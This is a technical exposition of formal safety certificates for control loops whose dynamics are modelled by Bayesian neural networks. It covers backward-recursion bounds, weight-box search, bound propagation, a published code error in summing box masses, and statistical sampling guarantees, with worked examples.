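Suppose the state is one-dimensional ($n = 1$) and $\eta = 0.99$. The last three cells on the line, from left to right, are B, A and the goal. The controller does not change over time. For a given weight vector, a cell's landing region is where the whole cell moves in one step, noise band included. From A, the landing region lies entirely in the goal for 0.95 of the posterior. From B, it lies within A and the goal combined for 0.90 of the posterior, including 0.30 for which it lies entirely in the goal. For all other weight vectors, the landing region extends beyond the three cells, where the bound is 0.

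At step $N$ only the goal has a positive value. One step earlier, A gets

$$K_{N-1}(A) = 1 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 = 0.941.$$

At step $N-2$ it is possible to give B credit for reaching A. With a single threshold at 0.941, the whole 0.90 counts, and all of it counts as if it had landed in A:

$$K_{N-2}(B) = 0.941 \times 0.99 \times 0.90 = 0.838.$$

With another threshold at 1, the 0.30 that goes straight to the goal counts in full, and only the remaining 0.60 counts at A's value:

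$$K_{N-2}(B) = 0.99 \times (0.30 \times 1 + 0.60 \times 0.941) = 0.856.$$

| Step | Goal | A | B, one threshold | B, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $N-1$ | 1 | 0.941 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| $N-2$ | 1 | 0.941 | 0.838 | 0.856 |

The 0.297 in the middle row is $0.99 \times 0.30$, since from B only the direct route is short enough when one move is left. Positive values spread outwards from the goal, one move at a time. In this example, going back further does not change the values.

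### Why the bound is sound

The theorem of Wicker and colleagues states that for every cell and step

$$K_k(q) \le \inf_{x \in q} V_k(x),$$

provided that no weight vector belongs to two of the sets $H_i$. Overlaps can occur because neighbouring bins share an edge. If every cell in a landing region has exactly the value $v_i$, the weight vector fits both bins, and the sum would count it twice. One can always remove the overlap, for instance by assigning such vectors to the upper bin.

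The proof is again by induction from step $N$, where the bound holds by construction. Assume that it holds at step $k+1$, and take any $x$ in a permitted cell $q$ outside the goal. Changing the order of integration gives

$$V_k(x) = \int \Big[ \int V_{k+1}\big(f^w(x, \pi_k(x)) + \gamma\big)\, \mathcal{N}(\gamma \mid 0, \sigma^2 I)\, d\gamma \Big]\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

Everything from here on makes the right-hand side smaller or leaves it as it is. $V_{k+1}$ is a probability and therefore never negative, so one may drop all noise outside the band. Within the band, one may replace $V_{k+1}$ by its smallest value, which leaves the probability of the band as a factor. The inner integral is therefore at least

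$$\eta^n \min_{\gamma \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} V_{k+1}\big(f^w(x, \pi_k(x)) + \gamma\big).$$

Next, one may drop every weight vector outside the sets $H_i$, again because nothing in the integral is negative. For a weight vector in $H_i$, the induction hypothesis gives $V_{k+1} \ge K_{k+1}$ at every point of the landing region, and the definition of $H_i$ gives $K_{k+1} \ge v_{i-1}$ there. Summing over the bins produces exactly $K_k(q)$. The sets $H_i$ don't depend on where in the cell $x$ lies, so the inequality holds for the worst state in the cell too. (The last lines of the printed proof have $v_i$ where the argument needs $v_{i-1}$. With the upper edge the inequality could fail.)

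The proof uses only the lower edge of each bin. The upper edge serves to sort the weight vectors, and a vector whose landing region straddles two bins belongs to neither $H_i$, although its worst landing cell may still have a good value. One could keep such vectors without harming the proof. Let $m_w$ be the smallest value of $K_{k+1}$ in the landing region of $w$. Then

$$\eta^n \int m_w \; p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

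is also a valid lower bound, and it is the best that any choice of bins can achieve.

The first line of the proof applies the whole posterior again at every step, so the certificate assumes that the weights are resampled at each step. The three cells show how the bound can fail without resampling. Without noise, the bound for B is $0.30 + 0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.87$. If the machine keeps one weight vector for the whole run, the 0.05 of the posterior that has no guarantee from A may lie entirely within the 0.60 that takes B to A. Then the guarantee covers only $0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85$ of the posterior, and 0.87 is not a valid bound.

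### Algorithm 1

The procedure that Wicker and colleagues run, their Algorithm 1, uses two bins, $[0, v_1]$ and $[v_1, 1]$. The lower bin contributes nothing because its lower edge is 0. That leaves a single threshold, which the algorithm chooses separately for each cell and step. Setting $K = 1$ for the goal cells and $K = 0$ for all others, it goes backwards through the steps and does the following for each cell $q$ outside the goal:

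1. Set $v_1$ to the largest value of $K_{k+1}$ within a distance $\rho_x$ of the cell.
2. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and widen it by a margin $\rho_w$ in every weight, which gives a weight box.
3. Compute a box of states that contains the landing regions of all weight vectors in the weight box.
4. Accept the weight box if $K_{k+1}$ is at least $v_1$ everywhere in that box of states.
5. After a fixed number of draws, remove overlaps between the accepted boxes, add up their posterior mass, and set $K_k(q)$ to $v_1$ times $\eta^n$ times this mass.

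(In the printed version the step counter runs from $N$ down to 1. The recursion needs it to run from $N-1$ down to 0.)

Step 3 also has to account for the controller, because different states in a cell can lead to different actions. If the controller is a lookup table with one action per cell, this requires no extra computation. If it is a neural network, one first has to compute a range that contains all its actions for states in the cell.

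The random draws in step 2 only propose boxes. Step 4 checks every weight vector in a box, including those that were not drawn, so the randomness does not weaken the proof. An unlucky set of draws gives a low bound, but the bound is still correct as long as step 5 computes the mass exactly or underestimates it.

Wicker and colleagues report that their choice of $v_1$ works well in practice and note that the bound is valid for any choice. The choice can still change the bound considerably. If $\rho_x$ is large enough for the neighbourhood of B to include the goal, then $v_1 = 1$, the algorithm accepts only weight boxes that go straight to the goal, and the bound for B is 0.297. With a smaller $\rho_x$, so that the neighbourhood includes only A, the bound is 0.838. A higher threshold makes each accepted weight vector count for more, but fewer are accepted. Since every threshold gives a valid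 bound, one can try several and keep the highest result. Crediting each weight box with the lowest $K_{k+1}$ in its own box of states would be better still, and it would need no further passes through the network because step 4 already computes that minimum.

### Where the bound loses ground

The formula requires every state in the cell to do well, so the worst one decides. For the puck, one can work out how much this costs even if the dynamics are known exactly and there is no noise. With the puck's time step of 0.35, the possible next positions from one cell span

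$$0.02 + 0.35 \times 0.08 = 0.048,$$

which is 2.4 cell widths, in each of the two directions. The landing region therefore overlaps three or four cells in each position coordinate, and one or two in each velocity coordinate. That makes between 9 and 64 cells in all, and the one with the lowest value sets the credit. The algorithm also encloses the region in a box, which adds combinations that cannot occur, such as the farthest position together with the lowest speed. If a single cell in the box has the value 0, the weight vector counts for nothing. Zeros can therefore spread backwards from an obstacle into cells from which the puck would in fact get past it. This is probably why the region behind the obstacle got a bound of 0 in the 2021 experiments, a result that Wicker and colleagues put down to the conservatism of the method in general.

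Smaller cells reduce this loss, but their number grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

The next loss comes from discarded mass. Weight vectors outside the accepted boxes count as certain failures, whether they are dangerous or the search just never covered them. This loss compounds over the steps. If the search finds 95 per cent of the usable mass at each step, the bound after ten steps is 60 per cent of what it could have been. In the extended study, Wicker and colleagues measured the effect directly. They certified BNNs with one, two and three hidden layers of 12 units each on half of the v1 state space, and the average bound fell from 0.811 to 0.763 and then to 0.621. When they repeated the three-layer computation with more draws from the posterior, the average rose to 0.867, many cells went from 0 to above 0.6, and the running time grew by half. So at least 0.246 of the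 three-layer model's original shortfall came from the search rather than from the model or the controller. The first three averages are therefore poor evidence about the effect of depth, since the deepest model had a higher average than the shallowest once it had more draws.

Coarse bins round a landing region's true worst value down to the lower edge of its bin. This lowered the result only from 0.856 to 0.838 in the three-cell example, but with fixed bins the loss can be much larger over a long run. Suppose 0.999 of the posterior moves each cell in a chain into the next, there is no noise, and there are ten bins of width 0.1. The first cell lands in the goal, whose value of 1 is rounded down to 0.9, so the cell gets 0.899. That value is rounded down to 0.8, so the next cell back gets 0.799. The value drops by about another 0.1 with each cell, and the tenth gets 0, although the correct product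 is $0.999^{10} = 0.990$. Algorithm 1 avoids this loss by using the value of a nearby cell as its threshold, so it does not round that value down.

### The ceiling set by the noise band

The remaining loss comes from cutting off the noise, and it differs from the others in that neither smaller cells nor more draws reduce it. Each backward step multiplies the bound by $\eta^n$. If a cell is at least $k$ steps from the goal under every weight vector, its bound cannot exceed

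$$\eta^{nk},$$

however good the controller and however narrow the posterior. The induction is short: such a cell can only land in cells that are at least $k-1$ steps away, whose bounds are at most $\eta^{n(k-1)}$, and the new step contributes another factor of $\eta^n$. For the puck, with $n = 4$, the ceiling is:

| Steps to the goal | $\eta = 0.99$ | $\eta = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
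| 5 | 0.818 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.669 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 0.448 | 0.992 |
| 50 | 0.134 | 0.980 |

The numbers for $\eta = 0.99$ are low because the proof counts a run as a failure whenever any noise coordinate leaves its band. Over ten steps the puck's noise has 40 coordinates, and at least one of them leaves its band in about a third of all runs. Most of these runs would still reach the goal, since a slightly larger push than usual would rarely make the puck miss. The effect would be worse for a safety probability, because the puck has to stay in the permitted region until step $N$ and no goal ends the multiplication early. Over 50 steps, the bound could not exceed 0.134 for any starting state.

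A larger $\eta$ fixes this. Going from 0.99 to 0.9999 widens the band from $2.58\sigma$ to $3.89\sigma$, so the landing regions grow and some weight vectors no longer qualify. If $\sigma$ is small compared with a cell, these effects are small and the ceiling almost disappears. A certificate over a long horizon would presumably use a value like this.

Wicker and colleagues state that they used 0.99, but some of their results are hard to reconcile with that value. For layout v1, with a controller chosen to raise the bound, the extended study reports an average bound of 0.789 over all cells and a bound above 0 for 80.8 per cent of them. The average over the cells with a bound above 0 is therefore $0.789/0.808 = 0.976$. With 0.99, however, no cell outside the goal can have a bound above 0.961, even if it is one step from the goal and the computation loses nothing else.

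Goal cells have the value 1 under any controller, so they would raise the average if it includes them. To raise it to 0.789, they would have to make up about a third of all cells. But in the same table, the original controller's average over all cells on the same layout is only 0.212. If both averages cover the same cells, at most 21 per cent of them can be goal cells, and the highest possible average for the improved controller is then 0.785.

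The 2021 results also include bounds above the ceiling. For a simulated hovercraft, Wicker and colleagues report an average bound of 0.971 over starting states near the goal. They list five state dimensions, so the ceiling one step from the goal is 0.951. Their equations of motion have only four, for which the ceiling would be 0.961. For the puck without obstacles, they describe bounds close to 1 on the order of ten steps from the goal, where the ceiling is 0.67.

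The two papers do not contain enough information to reconcile these numbers with the printed recursion. The experiments may have used a larger $\eta$ than stated, in which case the reported bounds stand. Alternatively, the averages may cover different sets of cells from one column to the next, or the computation may have omitted the factor $\eta^n$. The extended study's procedure for choosing actions does omit this factor when comparing them, which is harmless for the comparison, but a value computed that way is not a proven bound. For a cell five steps from the goal, the omission would inflate the result by up to 22 per cent. None of this affects the theorem, and Wicker and colleagues have published their code, so a rerun that records $\eta$ and the share of goal cells could resolve the discrepancy. Until then, the reported averages are safer as a guide to which controllers and models are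 easier to certify than as certified probabilities.

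## Bounding the share of the posterior that moves a whole region safely

For each cell and each step, Algorithm 1 requires the share of the posterior that lies on weight vectors carrying the entire cell to states with a high enough bound. This involves only one prediction, but the states and the weights vary together, and the problem is already hard with a few hundred weights.

### What a weight vector has to achieve

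Fix a cell $q$, a step $k$ and a threshold $v$. The weight vectors that count form the set

$$H(q) = \big\{ w : K_{k+1}\big(f^w(x, \pi_k(x)) + \gamma\big) \ge v \ \text{ for all } x \in q,\ \gamma \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n \big\},$$

where $K_{k+1}$ at a point means the value of the cell that contains it.

Requiring a single network to work for every state in a cell can underestimate the probability of landing safely. Suppose half of the posterior overshoots from the left side of the cell and the other half overshoots from the right side. The probability of landing safely from any given state is then 0.5, but no network works for the whole cell, so $H(q)$ is empty. Wicker and colleagues showed in 2020 that the mass of such a set never exceeds the probability of landing safely from the worst single state, so any error is an underestimate.

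Nobody can write down $H(q)$ explicitly. Even with a fixed weight vector, deciding whether a network maps a whole input region into a given output set is NP-complete. Exact solvers can still handle small networks, usually by turning the question into a mixed-integer linear program. But Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that these programs can't be used directly when the weights vary too, because each layer then multiplies unknown weights by outputs that also depend on unknown weights. Wicker and colleagues therefore look for a part of $H(q)$ made up of weight boxes, each of which they can check as a whole.

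### Passing a box of weights through a layer

The method draws a weight vector from the posterior and widens every entry into an interval. The algorithm printed in 2020 sets the width using each weight's variance, whereas the published code uses the standard deviation. Interval bound propagation then evaluates the network with intervals in place of numbers. The product of a weight and an input takes its smallest and largest values at endpoints of their intervals, so four multiplications are enough to find both. Adding the smallest products and the smallest bias gives the lower end of the unit's range, and adding the largest gives the upper end. If the activation function is increasing, applying it to these two ends gives the ends of the unit's output range. The whole pass takes as much computation as four ordinary evaluations of the network.

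For example, a layer might have one output and two inputs: a state $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and a push $u$ between −0.2 and 0.1. In the weight box, the weight on $x$ ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, the weight on $u$ from 0.3 to 0.5, and the bias from −0.05 to 0.05.

| Quantity | Corner products | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1 x$ | 0.36, 0.54, 0.44, 0.66 | 0.36 to 0.66 |
| $w_2 u$ | −0.06, 0.03, −0.10, 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.05 |
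| Sum with bias | | 0.21 to 0.76 |
| With a noise band of ±0.04 | | 0.17 to 0.80 |

If the next bound is high enough only between 0 and 0.75, the method rejects this box. Halving the width of all three weight intervals gives a final range of 0.225 to 0.74, so the method accepts the narrower box. But if the posterior is centred on the box and the original intervals extend two standard deviations to each side, the narrower box contains only 0.32 of the posterior mass, compared with 0.87 for the original.

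The rejected box may in fact be harmless. Suppose the controller follows the rule $u = 0.7 - 1.5x$, so that it pushes hardest when $x$ is lowest. The upper end of 0.80 combines a state of 0.6 with a push of 0.1, which this controller applies only at 0.4. Linear bound propagation can keep track of such connections. It bounds each product by a linear function of the weight and the input, for instance

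$$Wz \le W^U z + z^L W - W^U z^L,$$

where $L$ and $U$ mark the lower and upper ends of an interval. Applying this to both products and inserting the controller's rule gives

$$w_1 x + w_2 u + b \;\le\; 0.35x + 0.4w_1 - 0.2w_2 + b + 0.01 \;\le\; 0.65.$$

With noise the upper end is 0.69. The lower end comes to 0.26, so the wide box passes.

In the closed-loop algorithm, Wicker and colleagues pass on only a box of the controller's actions, which discards this connection. If each cell has a single action, there is no such connection to lose. The gain from linear bounds then comes from hidden units that depend on the same inputs. Wicker and colleagues measured the trade-off in 2020 on a network with 512 hidden units that advises aircraft on how to avoid a collision. For one property and 10,500 draws, linear bounds certified a probability of 0.980 in 723 seconds, while interval bounds certified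 0.974 in 136 seconds. The running times are informative, but the study's code for adding up the boxes contained an error.

### Adding up the accepted boxes

If the posterior is Gaussian with independent weights, the mass of a box is a product with one factor per weight. For a box with sides $[l_j, u_j]$, means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $s_j$, it is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n_w} \frac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{u_j - \mu_j}{\sqrt{2}\, s_j}\right) - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{l_j - \mu_j}{\sqrt{2}\, s_j}\right)\right].$$

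If the accepted boxes don't overlap, the bound is the sum of their masses. For overlapping boxes, one has to subtract the mass that the sum counts more than once, which is laborious for many boxes because every subset of them can share an overlap. Leaving out boxes until no two overlap also gives a valid bound, and so does keeping only the largest box.

Batten and colleagues found that the published code of 2020 did the sum and the product in the wrong order. For each weight separately, it merged the intervals of all accepted boxes, then multiplied the resulting probabilities. For example, with two independent standard normal weights, there might be two accepted boxes, one with both weights between −1 and 0 and one with both between 0 and 1. Together they hold 0.233 of the mass. The code would merge the intervals to −1 to 1 for each weight and return 0.466, because it also counts the two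 unchecked boxes in which the weights have opposite signs.

The error grows with the number of weights. Suppose the method draws 100 vectors of 554 independent Gaussian weights, extends each vector into a box by one standard deviation in each direction, and accepts all the boxes. Together the boxes hold less than $10^{-89}$ of the posterior mass. But their intervals cover nearly the whole range of each weight, so the faulty calculation puts the mass at roughly one half.

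Batten and colleagues asked two outside experts to review the code, without hinting that anything was wrong, and both independently found the same mistake. The method is sound, but the 2020 values are too high. For an image classifier with two layers of 512 units, the original study reported a bound within 5 per cent of an estimate from sampled networks. With corrected code, Batten and colleagues certified 22 per cent on average for a network of that size.

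They examined only the 2020 code, and the 2021 closed-loop study has its own code. That study also uses variational inference, so someone should check its code for the same mistake. But the mistake can't explain the bounds above the ceiling of $\eta^n$, because merged intervals never yield a mass above 1.

### What 554 weights do to a box

For the puck's network, with its 50 hidden units, the product has 554 factors. If the weights are independent Gaussians and the box extends $c$ standard deviations to each side of the posterior mean, the box has posterior mass $\mathrm{erf}(c/\sqrt{2})^{554}$. At $c = 2$ each factor is 0.954, so on average 25 of the 554 weights in a random draw lie outside their intervals, and a single such weight is enough to put the draw outside the box.

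Algorithm 1 does worse than this because it centres its boxes on random draws, which have extreme values in some weights. The average mass of a box is then $\mathrm{erf}(c/2)^{554}$.

| Half-width of the box, in standard deviations of each weight | Mass, centred on the mean | Average mass, centred on a random draw | Half-width of the output range, in standard deviations of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
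| 2 | $6 \times 10^{-12}$ | $7 \times 10^{-42}$ | 14 |
| 3 | 0.22 | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ | 21 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 28 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 35 |

The last column is a rough calculation for one output coordinate at a single state. It keeps the first layer fixed, sets every hidden unit to 0.5 and gives all last-layer weights the same standard deviation $s$. The output then has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{13.5} = 3.7s$, but it can move by $26cs$ in each direction within the box. The interval calculation is exact for this layer, so a better propagation method would not reduce this range. The box includes combinations in which all 51 weights deviate from their means in the same direction, which almost never happens under the posterior. The output lies within about 2.1 standard deviations of its mean in 97 per cent of draws, but a proof that uses a box holding 97 per cent of the mass must allow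 for 28 standard deviations.

The box can therefore pass only if the posterior is very narrow. If the range may extend 0.01 to each side, half the width of one of the puck's position cells, then $s$ must be below about $10^{-4}$ at $c = 4$. The image classifiers in the 2020 experiments had standard deviations of about $10^{-5}$, according to Batten and colleagues. A narrow posterior makes this step easier whether it is well-founded or overconfident.

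The boxes need to be wider, because adding more narrow ones covers too little of the posterior. A box with a half-width of 2 holds at most $6 \times 10^{-12}$ of the mass wherever it is centred, so certifying half of the posterior for a single cell and step would take at least 80 billion such boxes. The proof holds however the boxes are chosen, so Algorithm 1 could be improved with little extra computation by trying the posterior mean as the first centre.

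In 2021, Wicker and colleagues varied the number of draws and the width of the margins on a simulated car with 23 state variables and two controls, which they describe as 25-dimensional. The property covered a single step and required that the action not take the car further from the goal. More draws and wider margins each raised the bound considerably, though Wicker and colleagues warn that too wide a margin can lower it again.

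The car's network has about 6,300 weights. If these are independent, a box around a random draw must extend five standard deviations to each side to hold even 0.08 of the posterior mass on average. At four, it holds about $10^{-13}$, and thousands of extra draws would not visibly change the result. More draws can therefore help as much as reported only if the boxes are very wide. With the faulty addition in the 2020 code, however, they would raise the result at almost any margin, so this experiment is particularly worth rerunning.

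### Letting the box grow

The best width differs from one region to the next, so no fixed margin suits them all. Batten and colleagues start with a small box around each draw, widen it in equal steps until the check fails, and keep the last box that passed. They call this Pure Iterative Expansion. With the same draws and the same initial margin, it can't do worse than fixed boxes, because it tries the fixed box first.

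Their second algorithm, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion, also uses the direction in which each weight affects safety. If raising a weight improves the safety margin, the box extends further upwards in that weight than downwards. If a weight has no effect, the box extends further both ways. ReLU networks often have such weights, because a weight that feeds an inactive unit does not affect the output while the unit stays inactive. The algorithm uses the gradient only to choose the box's shape, and bound propagation still checks the whole box. Batten and colleagues state that this version also always matches or beats fixed boxes, but their proof doesn't quite apply to it, because its first box is already larger than the fixed one and may fail where the fixed one passes.

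They tested the algorithms on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10) and gave each method the same number of bound propagations per image. The numbers are average certified probabilities, in per cent, that a network drawn from the posterior classifies an image correctly under every permitted change to it.

| Network | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Gradient-guided boxes |
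|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

Computing the gradients added at most 3.3 per cent to the running time, and using them raised the bound on one photograph from 36.5 to 97.8 per cent. For the last row, Batten and colleagues allowed no change to the photographs. The network classified 72 per cent of them correctly, but the best average bound was half of that, and variation in the input can't explain the gap.

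On the digit networks, the bound rose visibly above zero only after eight rounds of widening the boxes, and it reached its maximum after at most 13. For one of these networks, 89.1 per cent of the correctly classified images had a bound either above 99.9 per cent or below 0.1 per cent. The product formula predicts such jumps. The digit network with 128 hidden units has about 102,000 weights, so a box centred on the mean holds 0.002 of the posterior mass if it extends four standard deviations either side, and 0.94 if it extends five. A useful certificate for a region depends on the box growing through that interval before the check fails.

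Growing the boxes could replace the fixed margin in Algorithm 1 without changing the proof, but it would require more propagations for every cell and step. The gradient-guided version would need some adaptation because it assumes that a single linear inequality describes the acceptable outputs. A box of good cells imposes two inequalities per state coordinate, or eight for the puck, and changing a weight to help satisfy one can make another harder to satisfy. Batten and colleagues ran no closed-loop experiments.

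A 2023 extension by Wicker, Patane and co-authors adds upper bounds on the same probability, which help explain why a cell's lower bound is low. If the upper bound is also low, the cell has a low probability of being safe under the model. A wide gap between the two bounds suggests that the boxes cover too little of the posterior.

### Dual bounds and bounds on the mean

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and co-authors, 2021) uses Lagrangian duality instead of searching for boxes. Ordinary duality drops the requirement that each layer's output follow from its input and penalizes violations instead. Any choice of penalty rates (the multipliers) gives a valid bound, and good choices give tight ones. Berrada and co-authors replace the rates with functions, because a layer's output in a BNN is random even for a fixed input. According to Batten and colleagues, using the best possible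 functions would give the exact probability but may be impractical, while simpler classes of functions give lower bounds. In the extended closed-loop study, Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are tighter than those from intervals or linear functions. They say the computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, and they use box propagation for their own certificates.

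BNN-DP, by Adams, Patane and co-authors (2023), bounds the mean prediction (the network's output averaged over the posterior) for all inputs in a region. It combines dynamic programming with bound propagation and convex relaxations. The dynamic programming runs over the network's layers, not over time.

A bound on the mean doesn't provide the probability that Algorithm 1 requires. Suppose half of the networks send the puck into the post to the left of a gap and the other half send it into the post to the right. The mean prediction passes through the middle of the gap, even though every network predicts a collision. Wicker and colleagues (2020) relate the two quantities through Markov's inequality. If an output can't be negative, the probability that it exceeds $a$ is at most its mean divided by $a$. A known mean therefore gives an upper bound on the probability, but a certificate requires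 a lower bound.

The exact recursion defines $V_k(x)$ as the average of $V_{k+1}$ over the next state. Bounding the average of $K_{k+1}$ for every state in a cell would therefore give the new bound directly, without thresholds or weight boxes. To do this, BNN-DP would have to handle a function with jumps at the cell borders, or a smoother function that stays below it.

*Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the average of a chosen function of the output, either over all outcomes or over only the worst ones, such as the worst quarter. Its tool, RAC-BNN, samples inputs and weight vectors, computes the outputs and adds a margin for sampling error. The paper compares RAC-BNN with BNN-DP by the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average.

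| Task | BNN-DP: gap | BNN-DP: seconds | RAC-BNN: gap | RAC-BNN: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine curve | 0.065 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Robot arm with eight links | 0.137 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.572 | 25.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

On the digits, the score runs from −1 to 1, so a gap of 1.572 excludes very little. BNN-DP's bounds hold for every input in the region, whereas Zhang and colleagues draw their inputs from a distribution, so their average also runs over the inputs and can hide a few bad states. Their guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, and narrow margins require many samples. For the robot arm, a margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 70,000 samples for the full average and 1.1 million for the worst quarter.

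| Method | What it bounds | Closed-loop use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed boxes (Wicker and colleagues) | Probability over weights | Yes, in 2021 and in the extended study |
| Growing boxes (Batten and colleagues) | Probability over weights | None reported; tested on image classifiers |
| Functional multipliers (Berrada and co-authors) | Probability over weights, by Batten and colleagues' account | The extended study cites their cost and uses boxes |
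| BNN-DP (Adams and co-authors) | Mean prediction | None in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues |
| RAC-BNN (Zhang and colleagues) | Mean, or mean of the worst outcomes | Future work, for loops in which the BNN is the controller |

### When the posterior is a list of networks

The difficulty with the 554 factors arises from a Gaussian posterior. If one takes HMC's list of weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$ as the posterior, its mass sits on $M$ points and the boxes become unnecessary. One passes the cell, its actions and the noise band through each network in turn, with fixed weights, and counts how many pass:

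$$\text{mass} = \frac{\text{number of networks that pass}}{M}.$$

With 500 samples, the mass changes in steps of 0.002. The output ranges are also narrower because the weights are fixed and no longer widen them. In the small layer above, weights of 1 and 0.4 with a bias of 0 give a range of 0.28 to 0.68, compared with 0.17 to 0.80 for the wide box.

Once its weights are fixed, a Bayesian neural network is an ordinary network, so all verification tools for ordinary networks apply to it. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on this observation. An exact solver could re-examine the networks that interval propagation rejects and recover those rejected only because the intervals were too loose.

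In 2020 Wicker and colleagues suggested another way to handle HMC: keep the boxes and estimate their mass by Monte Carlo sampling. An estimated mass can be too high, so the resulting safety bound would no longer be proven. The estimate would also be close to zero for a network with many weights. If the posterior resembles 554 independent Gaussians, a fresh sample has about a five in a billion chance of falling into a box that extends three standard deviations to each side of another sample.

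The count is exact for the list but doesn't give a certain bound for the distribution from which HMC drew it. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the true posterior lies on networks that send the puck into the obstacle from any state. A list of 500 independent samples misses all of these networks with probability $0.999^{500} = 0.61$, and HMC samples are usually correlated, which makes a miss more likely. After a miss, every cell can get full credit. Yet with per-step sampling from the true posterior, a 50-step run would include at least one dangerous network with probability $1 - 0.999^{50} = 0.049$. Accounting for this difference requires a confidence bound on the sampling error, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

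## Estimating the probability by sampling weights and trajectories

A Gaussian posterior over 554 weights is easy to sample from, even though it is hard to cover with weight boxes. One can draw a weight vector, simulate the loop with it for $N$ steps, record whether the run succeeded, and repeat. The share of successful runs estimates the reach-avoid probability, and a standard inequality bounds the estimate's likely error. This method requires no partition of the state space or integral over the weights, but its guarantee covers fewer starting states and holds only with a stated confidence.

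### How many runs it takes

Fix a starting state. Let $p$ be its reach-avoid probability under the model and $\hat p$ the share of successes in $M$ independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the estimate misses by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $M$ gives the required number of runs:

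$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At 99 per cent confidence ($\delta = 0.01$), an error of at most 0.05 takes 1,060 runs and an error of at most 0.01 takes 26,492, because the number of runs is inversely proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Raising the confidence to 99.9999 per cent at an error of at most 0.05 increases the number of runs only to 2,902.

If every run succeeds, a simpler rule gives a stronger guarantee. A system that fails in at least 1 per cent of runs completes $M$ runs without a failure with probability at most $0.99^M$, which drops below 0.01 at $M = 459$. After 459 runs without a failure, one can therefore put the failure rate below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. One has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because anyone who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 459 successful runs in a row even from a system that fails 2 per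 cent of the time. A plan that allows for one failure needs 662 runs for the same guarantee.

Neither formula contains the number of weights or the dimension of the state, because each run is recorded only as a success or failure. So the simulated car, with 23 state variables and about 6,300 weights, needs as many runs as the puck. For the puck, 1,060 runs of 50 steps require 53,000 evaluations of a small network, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. Wicker and colleagues report that certifying a horizon of 50 steps took 6 hours on 90 logical processor cores, although that computation covers every cell.

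Hoeffding's inequality holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of successes and is usually tighter. On layout v1, for example, the controller that Wicker and colleagues learned from data succeeded in 78.9 per cent of 500 simulated runs. At 99 per cent confidence, the success probability is at least 0.72 by Hoeffding's inequality and at least 0.74 by Clopper–Pearson. The average certified bound for this controller was 0.212, but that average is taken over the whole state space, whereas the runs pictured in the study begin at one initial state. The count of successes bounds the success rate only under the dynamics that produced the runs. Wicker and colleagues describe some of their pictured runs as simulations on the BNN in one place and as runs in the real environment in another.

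Both calculations require independent runs, so each run needs its own draw of the weights. If 20 networks are drawn and each is used for 53 runs, there are 1,060 runs in total. But when the weights stay fixed and there is little noise, all 53 runs of a network tend to end the same way, so the sample gives little more information than 20 independent runs. The sampling method of Zhang and colleagues appears to have this weakness, because it draws one set of inputs and one set of weight vectors and combines them into outputs, then applies bounds that assume the outputs are independent. Correlated HMC samples are not independent either, and drawing at random from a stored list of them gives a result that holds only for that list.

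### What a count of successes leaves open

The count applies to one starting state. If the starting state is instead drawn at random for each run, the result applies to the average over that distribution, and the average failure probability can be low even when every run from some region fails. After 459 clean runs, the guarantee still allows for failure from just under 1 per cent of the starting volume. A cube of that volume spans 32 per cent of the range in every coordinate in four dimensions, and 56 per cent in eight. A puck that always starts in such a region would fail every time without contradicting the guarantee.

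The estimate also depends on other conditions of the runs. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, applied the sample-size formula to a simulated car at a roundabout. Their BNN is the controller, not the plant, and turns a camera image into a steering angle. They trained it in clear midday weather with three inference methods, then estimated the probability that the car stays within its safety boundaries across several kinds of weather. The estimates were 0.91 for VI, 0.766 for HMC and 0.58 for dropout, each within 0.05. Dropout had a perfect score in the training weather and 0.87 before they added rain, so its 0.58 depends on the particular mix of weather as much as on the controller.

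In these runs the car always steers by the BNN's most likely class, so the randomness comes from the simulator, not from sampling weights. Michelmore and colleagues do sample weights to estimate the probability that a sampled network's steering angle is close to the chosen one. When this probability falls below 0.7, the car slows down, and below 0.6 it brakes and hands over to the driver. In a test with a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead, under unfamiliar conditions, these warnings and another based on mutual information raised the estimated safety probability from 0.00 to 0.90. Under familiar conditions the estimate was 1.00, and the car never handed over to the driver.

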